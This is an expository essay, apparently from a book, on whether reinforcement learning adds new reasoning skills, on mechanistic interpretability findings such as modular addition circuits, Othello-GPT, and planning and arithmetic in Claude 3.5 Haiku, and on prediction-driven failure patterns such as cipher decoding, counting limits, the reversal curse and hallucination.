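Training can only reinforce successes that occur. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one attempt will be right for 81 per cent of problems. If the chance is one in 10,000, the figure is 0.16 per cent, and training has almost no successes to reinforce. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes this dependence on existing successes as the theoretical basis for the view that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has already taught.

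The main evidence for that view comes from giving models many attempts. The pass@k measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Yue and others reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models when $k$ is small, but that the base models catch up when $k$ is large. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before this training and solved after it. The base model solved about 24 per cent of them on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.

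Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find where in a model's output the gain from reinforcement learning arises. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on 120 problems from AIME, an American contest for strong school students. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which fixing the first two tokens can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

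These results show that the base model could already carry out most of the steps, but not that the remaining 4 per cent is trivial. A weak chess player would also win many more games if a grandmaster chose one move in 25. Zhang and colleagues couldn't replace the trained model's choices with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". Favouring whole answers to which the base model already assigned a high probability didn't help on the contest problems either, so reinforcement learning had done more than make likely answers more likely.

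*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving sub-tasks that the model can already do and combining them. Suppose, for example, that a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the hard problem 36 per cent of the time, although it has learned no new kind of step. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in reinforcement learning and present at the end. These features are evidence of new abilities but don't establish them, because the base model might have done the same job in another way.

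Part of the dispute is about what "already able" means. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the argument that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's reasoning because the trained model never chooses tokens outside the base model's distribution. Taken literally, this excludes nothing, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any model will eventually write any proof if it makes enough attempts. If a capability means reliable success, a model that succeeds once in a million attempts doesn't have it, and training that raises the rate to 36 per cent brings the model much closer to having it. The 29 school problems are different, because a model that is right a quarter of the time before the extra training has plainly learned most of what it needs.

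The experiments with 29 problems and with borrowed tokens used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nearly always on mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also finds that a short run mainly taught the model to format its answers, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent even when the scoring ignored format. Much longer runs on larger models may therefore add more. For the models tested so far, the evidence counts against Piper's view that almost all intelligent behaviour comes from the later stages. It counts equally against the claim that prediction can't teach reasoning, because any ability that reinforcement learning brought out in these base models had to come from pretraining.

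## What has been found inside trained networks?

Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 correctly. It may have carried out a method of addition, retrieved a stored answer, or combined several rules of thumb that happened to give 85. The same multiplications and additions can implement any of these, so we can't tell which one the model used from its list of operations or its answer. But researchers can record every number a network computes and change any of them while it runs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's procedure (its algorithm, in Marr's terms) in this way.

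### Probing and intervention

A network's weights stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input, such as the 16 that *microgpt* produces for the letter "m" after attention. A probe is a second, much smaller program that researchers train to predict a property of the input from these activations. To test whether a model's activations contain information about tense, for example, they could collect its activations for thousands of sentences, label each sentence as past or present, train the probe on most of this data and test it on the rest.

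A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, we might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. A powerful probe may also compute much of the property on its own, from traces of the input that any network would preserve. Researchers therefore often train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

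In an intervention, researchers change some activations, let the network finish its calculation, and see how the output changes. If they replace the activations that encode past tense with those for present tense, and the model then writes "walks" instead of "walked", the model was using those activations. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes the activations or sets them to zero. Swapping values is usually a better test, because almost any damage can make a network worse, but researchers with a correct account of the network should be able to predict which new answer a swap will produce.

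### Addition on a circle

The best-known case of a fully worked-out method is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count starts again at 0 after 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

A clock adds modulo 12. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because the hour hand goes past the top and starts again. Each hour turns the hand by 30 degrees, so we can represent the number $a$ by the angle $wa$, with $w=30°$, and describe the position of the hand by the cosine and sine of that angle. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position for the sum:

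$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 9 + 5, the angles are 270 and 150 degrees. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position for two o'clock.

The network still has to turn this position into a score for every possible answer $c$. It uses a third identity:

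$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and lower for every other number. In the clock example, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 positions on a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to separate them reliably. The network avoids this by using five circles. Each step is 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

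Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the weights and activations, then tested whether the network depended on them. When they kept only the parts of the nonlinear units' output that matched the identities for $a+b$, the loss fell by 77 per cent, so the discarded parts were mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from guessing uniformly among 113 numbers.

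This network first used a different method, memorising the training pairs during the first 1,400 rounds of training and doing badly on all the others. The circular method then developed over the next 8,000 rounds, although the scores on both sets of pairs hardly moved. Nanda and colleagues detected the change by deleting the five frequencies from the output and measuring the loss on the training pairs. The deletion raised the loss more and more as training continued, so the network was relying less on memory. Accuracy on new pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 rounds, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

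The same layers, with the same operations, first implemented a lookup table and then a general method. Both fit the training pairs almost perfectly, so the prediction loss differed little between them. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the circular method works with smaller ones. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, their networks kept the memorised answers and never learned to add new pairs.

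The result comes from a tiny network and an artificial task, and later work has complicated it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that other researchers found that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same sums, and proposes one abstract algorithm that would cover them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

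*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is $3^5$ and 6 is $3^3$, adding the exponents gives their product, $3^8$. Powers of 3 repeat after six steps, so this equals $3^2$, or 2, which is the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. For some time the task had seemed to need a messier method, because the networks appeared to use every frequency, but the paper attributes that impression to the wrong tool of analysis. When researchers fail to find a tidy method in a network, they may have looked for it in the wrong form.

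### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Telling which moves are legal requires knowing the colour of every disc, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games, each a list of legal but otherwise random moves. Each token stood for a square, such as A4. The input did not include the rules, which squares were adjacent, or the fact that there was a board. On new games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any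 game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A slightly more powerful probe with one nonlinear layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. The same probe got at least 25 per cent wrong on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't working out the board by itself.

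In the intervention, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe read one chosen square differently, for instance as black instead of white. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. On average, the network wrongly included or left out 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if its choices had not changed. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have taken those answers from a stored game, so it must have been using its record of the board.

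A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe could read the board. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes with every move. The earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence than before. It makes it less likely that the first result was a peculiarity of one network, but recovering a board from a network doesn't by itself show that the network uses it.

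### Intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Othello-GPT was not trained on text, but by 2025 researchers could trace parts of the calculation in a commercial assistant that was. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million "features". Many of these respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They traced how features affected one another on a given prompt to form a hypothesis, then tested it by intervening in the original model.

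When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model could have used a stored link from Dallas to Austin or identified the state first. The trace showed that it did both at once. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", and there was also a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. The researchers could also substitute places that aren't American states, but in some cases they had to activate the new features much more strongly, so the mechanism may not work the same way for every region.

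Lindsey and colleagues used rhyme to test whether a model that writes one token at a time can plan. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme, by promoting the comparison "like a".

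When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also forced either "rabbit" or "green" on a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In one case, a line about a peaceful night became one about a meadow's "verdant green". Interventions at other positions in the couplet had no such effect.

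This is good evidence that a model can plan even though it produces one token at a time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the rest or their tools missed the planning. A rhyme one line ahead is also a much smaller plan than the plot twists that Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt next-token training can teach. And because Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through several stages of training, the experiment can't show that pretraining alone produced the planning.

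The same methods showed that some features work across languages. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for "small" and "opposite", along with separate features for each language. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time, though they had to activate the new features at six times their normal strength.

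### Where to break a line

Printed text, source code and old emails often have lines of limited width. Line breaks are tokens, so a model trained on such text has to predict them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In one example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. If the next word is "tin", the line would reach 46 characters, so the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should start a new line. A person can judge this by eye, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't show how long each token is. It has to learn the token lengths, add up those in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract to find the space left, and compare that with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

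Gurnee and colleagues found activations for each of these quantities. The character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that winds through six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take up too much of the model's limited space, and placing the counts on a straight line, where 41 and 42 would be too close together to tell apart. A linear probe could estimate the count very accurately, but this showed only that the information was there, not whether the model stored it as a curve or as a single number that grows along the line of text.

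An attention head compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve so that it lines up with the other at a small offset. The head's score is then highest when the count is slightly below the width, much as the clock's score peaks at the right answer. A single head's output is nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two.

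To test this, they removed the six dimensions, which greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and hardly affected it otherwise. When they replaced the activations at the end of the example with those for a different count, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line. They could also disrupt the counting with particular sequences of characters, which they compare to visual illusions.

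The account of the last step is less complete. A simple rule based on the average positions of "space left" and "length of next word" distinguished real line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the shortfall comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Still, it is correct to say that Claude is "just predicting the next token" here, and it makes that prediction by counting, subtracting and comparing.

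### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds differently from the adder built from NAND gates, which works column by column and carries the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model computes 36 + 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the answer, at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a rough estimate is enough to settle on 95.

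The second calculation is a lookup in a table of one-digit sums that the model has memorised. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Its training text contains many such explanations, and it learned to produce them separately from learning to add.

Other research found even less of a unified method. Yaniv Nikankin and others reported in 2024 that several language models, including Meta's Llama 3, do arithmetic with what they called a "bag of heuristics". They used interventions to find which units mattered for arithmetic, and found that about 1.5 per cent of the units in a layer were enough for most of the models' performance. They then examined which inputs each of these units responded to. A unit might respond whenever the answer falls within some range, or whenever a number has a certain remainder, and it raises the probability of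 the answers that fit. No single unit computes the result, but several together can single it out. For 226 − 68, one unit might make answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another answers ending in 8, and a third answers below 165, and only 158 fits all three. Switching off the units whose rules applied to a problem lowered accuracy on it much more than switching off others.

These findings show that a model can add correctly without using the method taught in school. If its collection of rules reliably gives the right answer to two-digit sums, it can add two-digit numbers. The method does matter for longer sums. An adder extends to any length by repeating the same column, but the circuit for 36 + 59 doesn't explain how the model would add two 20-digit numbers. Even the circular method in Nanda and colleagues' network works only for the 113 numbers it was built around.

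Narrow rules can also be useful well beyond the problems where researchers first find them. The unit for 6 and 9 in Claude's lookup table was also active in an astronomical table, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this unit with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Stored answers to arithmetic questions can't explain this result, because nothing in the citation looks like a sum.

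### Good predictions without a coherent model

Keyon Vafa and others looked for cases where a network predicts well without learning the structure behind its data. In 2024 they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, but no map. The trained networks proposed a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time. In a network trained on shortest routes, a probe could also identify the current intersection from the activations about 90 per cent of the time. By the usual standards, this network seemed to have learned the map.

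Vafa and colleagues also compared pairs of routes that lead to the same intersection. The same turns are possible after either route, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes did so only about 10 per cent of the time. They also reconstructed the street map implied by its directions and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other streets. When they forced detours at about 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two thirds.

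A network trained on random routes through the streets did much better on these tests, probably because its training data included far more ways of reaching each intersection. Similarly, the Othello network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games passed the tests of coherence, while the one they had trained on championship games did badly. So these results don't contradict the Othello-GPT experiment. A network may learn a coherent board from one set of games and a patchy one from another, even though the rules, architecture and objective are the same.

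In 2025, Vafa and others did a similar experiment with orbits. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. Newton's law explains these orbits by a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

They then trained the network a little further to predict this force instead of the next position. A network that already represented masses and distances in a Newtonian way should have learned this quickly. Its predictions were poor, and an automatic search for a formula that fitted them found complicated expressions with little resemblance to Newton's law, a different one for each sample of solar systems.

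One can predict a planet's path without knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can extend an ellipse can predict where the planet will be next. The network really could predict orbits, but it lacked what Newton's law would have added, a way to use the same knowledge on a new problem. Vafa and colleagues' test is indirect, since it measures how easily the network learns something new, and the history of modular multiplication is a reason to be cautious about claiming that a network contains no tidy method. But the burden of proof here is on those who infer a physical theory from good predictions, and this network's excellent predictions were no guide to what it could do with forces.

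### How much researchers can explain in 2026

Most of what a large model does remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. Anthropic's blog post about the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, states that developers don't understand how models do most of the things they do. In July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann still judged that such methods fall far short of explaining all of a language model's behaviours and capabilities.

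Researchers have no agreed figure for the share they have explained, partly because they have no agreed standard for an explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation. Several algorithms can fit the same circuit, and an algorithm can run on more than one circuit, so an explanation that passes its tests may not be the only one that would. The work also takes a lot of manual effort. A search for the circuit responsible for next-token prediction in general may return the whole model.

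A finding about one model may not hold for another. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this. Pythia models, another family of transformers, also share a circuit across sizes, but it differs from GPT-2's. Sun and Toneva developed a way to estimate whether two models share a method without first identifying the method. On a scale from 0 to 1, models from the same family scored an average of 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. If the approach holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the result to a larger one in the same family. They would have to repeat the experiments for a model from another family, including those that gave evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses its rhymes in advance.

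## Does knowing the objective tell us where a system will fail?

Researchers know which objective a model's training started from, even when they can't fully explain its inner workings. Calling a model "just a next-token predictor" becomes useful when somebody works out which mistakes a next-token predictor should make and then checks for them, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did with their road maps.

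The best-known attempt to predict a system's failures from its objective is by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*. They compare language models to the human body, whose basic plan evolved in mammals that walked on four legs. Biologists attribute some human back pain to the strain of holding the spine upright. Similarly, a system that learned to predict internet text may keep tendencies that suit prediction when people use it for something else. They call these tendencies "embers of autoregression", after another name for next-token prediction. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places their method at Marr's computational level, because it starts from the problem the model had to solve and doesn't specify how the model solves it.

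### Why "owl" becomes "own"

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, so it shouldn't matter whether the solution is something people often write.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

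$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

For a cipher, the first factor measures how well a candidate solution fits the coded letters, and the second measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong candidate a zero on the first factor, so the second would make no difference. A trained network's estimates are rarely perfect, so wrong candidates keep a little probability, and the second factor favors the more common ones.

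Suppose a model is decoding a sentence about building a bridge that ends, oddly, in "their owl". It estimates that the coded letters fit "owl" 100 times better than "own", but that "own" is 10,000 times more likely to end such a sentence. The odds then favour "own", the wrong answer, by 100 to 1. If the model learned the cipher well enough that the letters fitted "owl" a million times better, the odds would favour "owl" by 100 to 1. The bias towards likely words should therefore shrink as the model improves at the task.

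McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *Embers of Autoregression*, a longer early version of the paper, that GPT-4 did write "own" when it decoded this sentence. The model also turned "otters" into "others" and "chanted" into "changed". They claim only that the model should behave as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it does.

The same reasoning predicts that a model will make more mistakes on a task that is rare in its training text, even if the task is no harder than a common one, because it has had little training on the task and its estimates of fit will be poor. Rare inputs should also cause mistakes, but only where the model depends on having seen that particular input before. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected input probability to matter less than the other two influences.

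### Results for GPT-4

To vary the probability of the answers, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones, then an improbable set by shuffling the words in those altered sentences. They encoded all three sets by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the news sentences correctly and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it got 97 per cent right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent if it was improbable.

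For the effect of rare tasks, they compared pairs of tasks that need the same skills. These are some of GPT-4's scores in the 2023 version, as percentages:

| Common task | Score | Counterpart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76 | Decode a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
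| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort them in reverse | 32 |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 82 | Sort them in descending order | 80 |

Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, so explanations of ciphers often use it. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last row is a useful check because the theory predicts almost no difference there. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often.

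When GPT-4 could make little progress decoding a message, it often produced a famous sentence. Given a message about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, it wrote the opening of Hamlet's best-known speech. This also fits the formula. If every candidate seems to fit the coded letters about equally badly, only the second factor separates them, and famous quotations score highly on it.

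The probability of the input made little difference on most tasks, as McCoy and colleagues had predicted. The exception was the task of giving a public figure's date of birth. The researchers had expected an effect in a case like this, since nobody can work out a date of birth from a name.

### Has the effect gone?

If the embers come from next-token prediction, training on a different objective might weaken them. OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems through a long chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version of o1 some of the same tests.

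On shift ciphers, o1 got 92 per cent of the most probable sentences right and 47 per cent of the least probable, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. Its accuracy fell by 45 percentage points between the most and least probable sentences, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 was much better at the task than GPT-4, but not clearly less sensitive to how probable the answer was.

The effect of task rarity nearly disappeared in o1, which scored 100 per cent on first-letter acronyms and 99.9 per cent on the rarer second-letter ones. Scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the words much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the sentences were improbable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than the rarer shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on second-letter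 acronyms than on first-letter ones to reach nearly the same accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may drift towards likely text while it writes its chain of thought, or it may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers sound. The researchers couldn't tell which was right because OpenAI showed users only the length of the chain of thought, not its contents.

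Later work on ciphers suggests that part of the problem is the lack of a clear procedure. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, two reasoning models from around the start of 2025, with prompts that set out a strategy for the task. The prompts raised accuracy more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, possibly because they explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The models' weights stayed the same, so the models already had some of what the uncommon shifts required.

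Counting has improved less. In the original experiments, models were often more accurate when the number of words in a list was a multiple of 10, and such numbers are especially common in text. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items to count. Every model whose limit they could determine counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, as one would expect from a system that falls back on common answers when it can't determine the right one.

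The objective explains the round numbers better than it explains the limit. One model, Claude Fable 5, could count to 317, far above the median, and we could not have predicted that from knowing the objective was next-token prediction. The limit also depended on the format. One model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. In six open-weight models, a probe could still recover some information about the true count from the early layers after the models had started giving wrong answers.

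Reasoning didn't help with this task on average. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning both on and off, and the median change in the limit was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They argue that a chain of thought can store a running total only if the model can tell which item the total belongs to, and that identical items give it no way to tell.

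So the embers have shrunk on tasks where the model can write out useful steps, but they still appear in harder versions of those tasks and in the amount of work the model does. Neither *Strategy-Induct* nor Dai and Fan repeated the comparison of probable and improbable sentences, so it's still unclear how much of that effect remains in 2026 models.

### Letters, reversed facts and invented birthdays

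Critics often cite three other failures as consequences of next-token prediction, but the objective plays a different part in each.

Many models have miscounted the "r"s in "strawberry", mainly because of their input format. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception. The objective isn't the cause, since *microgpt* has the same objective but receives every letter as a separate token.

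A model that reads text as tokens does not see the letters directly, but it can still know how words are spelled. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each formed a single token, and it got 99.9 per cent right. A model that can spell a word can write out its letters and then count them. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a letter-counting test of six models on five items, with 100 attempts at each item in each setting. The models were right 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high level of reasoning. On one item, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to 100 out of 100. Dai and Fan's strings differ from words because they can contain hundreds of identical items, while a word has only a few letters and the model knows their order.

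The reversal curse, which Berglund and others described in 2023, comes from the order of facts in the training text combined with an objective that runs from left to right. They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Training on this sentence makes the title more probable after the name, but it doesn't train the model to produce the name after the title. When asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time, presumably because people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" much more often than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

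Models can usually reverse the statement easily if it is in the prompt. The curse therefore affects how a model retrieves what it learned in training, and we can't conclude that the model is unable to draw the inference. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and others reduced the problem by training models on each text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed copies.

Confident false answers have a more complicated origin. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors trace them first to pretraining. A birthday follows no rule, so a model that hasn't learned somebody's birthday can't work it out. They prove that a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities must produce some false statements of this kind, even if its training text contains no errors. Well-calibrated means that things the model considers 70 per cent likely turn out true about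 70 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The intuition is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

Minimising the prediction loss pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities, and the rarity of the facts in the training data determines how often it will be wrong. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' results on the birthday task, where models did better on people with more probable names.

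The theorem covers base models, and later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and his co-authors blame the scoring of tests for discouraging this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns about 0.003 points on average, which is still better than nothing. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right can expect

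$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75.

An OpenAI comparison shows how much the scoring matters. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. A version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 52 per cent. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The GPT-5 result also shows that a model that began with next-token prediction doesn't have to make up an answer whenever it doesn't know one.

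### From "harder" to "impossible"

McCoy and colleagues predict that one task is harder than another for a language model, and they explicitly decline to claim that language models can't do a task. They could therefore use simple prompts, because comparing two tasks only required treating both alike, whereas showing that a model can't do a task would have required trying the best prompts available.

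A low score can show that a capability is missing under the conditions of the test. When asked directly, GPT-4 solved only 2 per cent of messages with a shift of 2, so it could not do the task reliably. That conclusion comes from the score, not from the analysis of the objective. The analysis suggested comparing a shift of 2 with a shift of 3 and correctly predicted that 2 would be harder, but it could not predict whether the scores would be 2 and 76 per cent or 97 and 99 per cent. How far one failed test counts against a model's underlying competence is a separate problem.

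A critic can accept this and still object that the embers reveal what kind of system a language model is. McCoy and colleagues have some sympathy with that view, writing that we should remember that language models are statistical next-word prediction systems, whatever else they may be. The embers have also persisted. Chain-of-thought prompts substantially raised GPT-4's scores on the ciphers, but the model still did better on common shifts and probable sentences. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the pattern from o1 either.

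The objection is right about one important point. Someone who can shift letters back by three places can also shift them back by two. A model that scores 76 per cent on the first task and 2 per cent on the second probably hasn't learned a general rule for shifting letters, and anyone who relied on its success with Caesar's cipher, the three-place shift, would be badly misled. The gap between the scores is good evidence about the method GPT-4 used and a good reason to test a model on rare cases before trusting it with them.

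The embers are weaker evidence about next-token prediction itself. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely sentences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better at tasks it had seen more often in training. They didn't train otherwise identical models on a different objective, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

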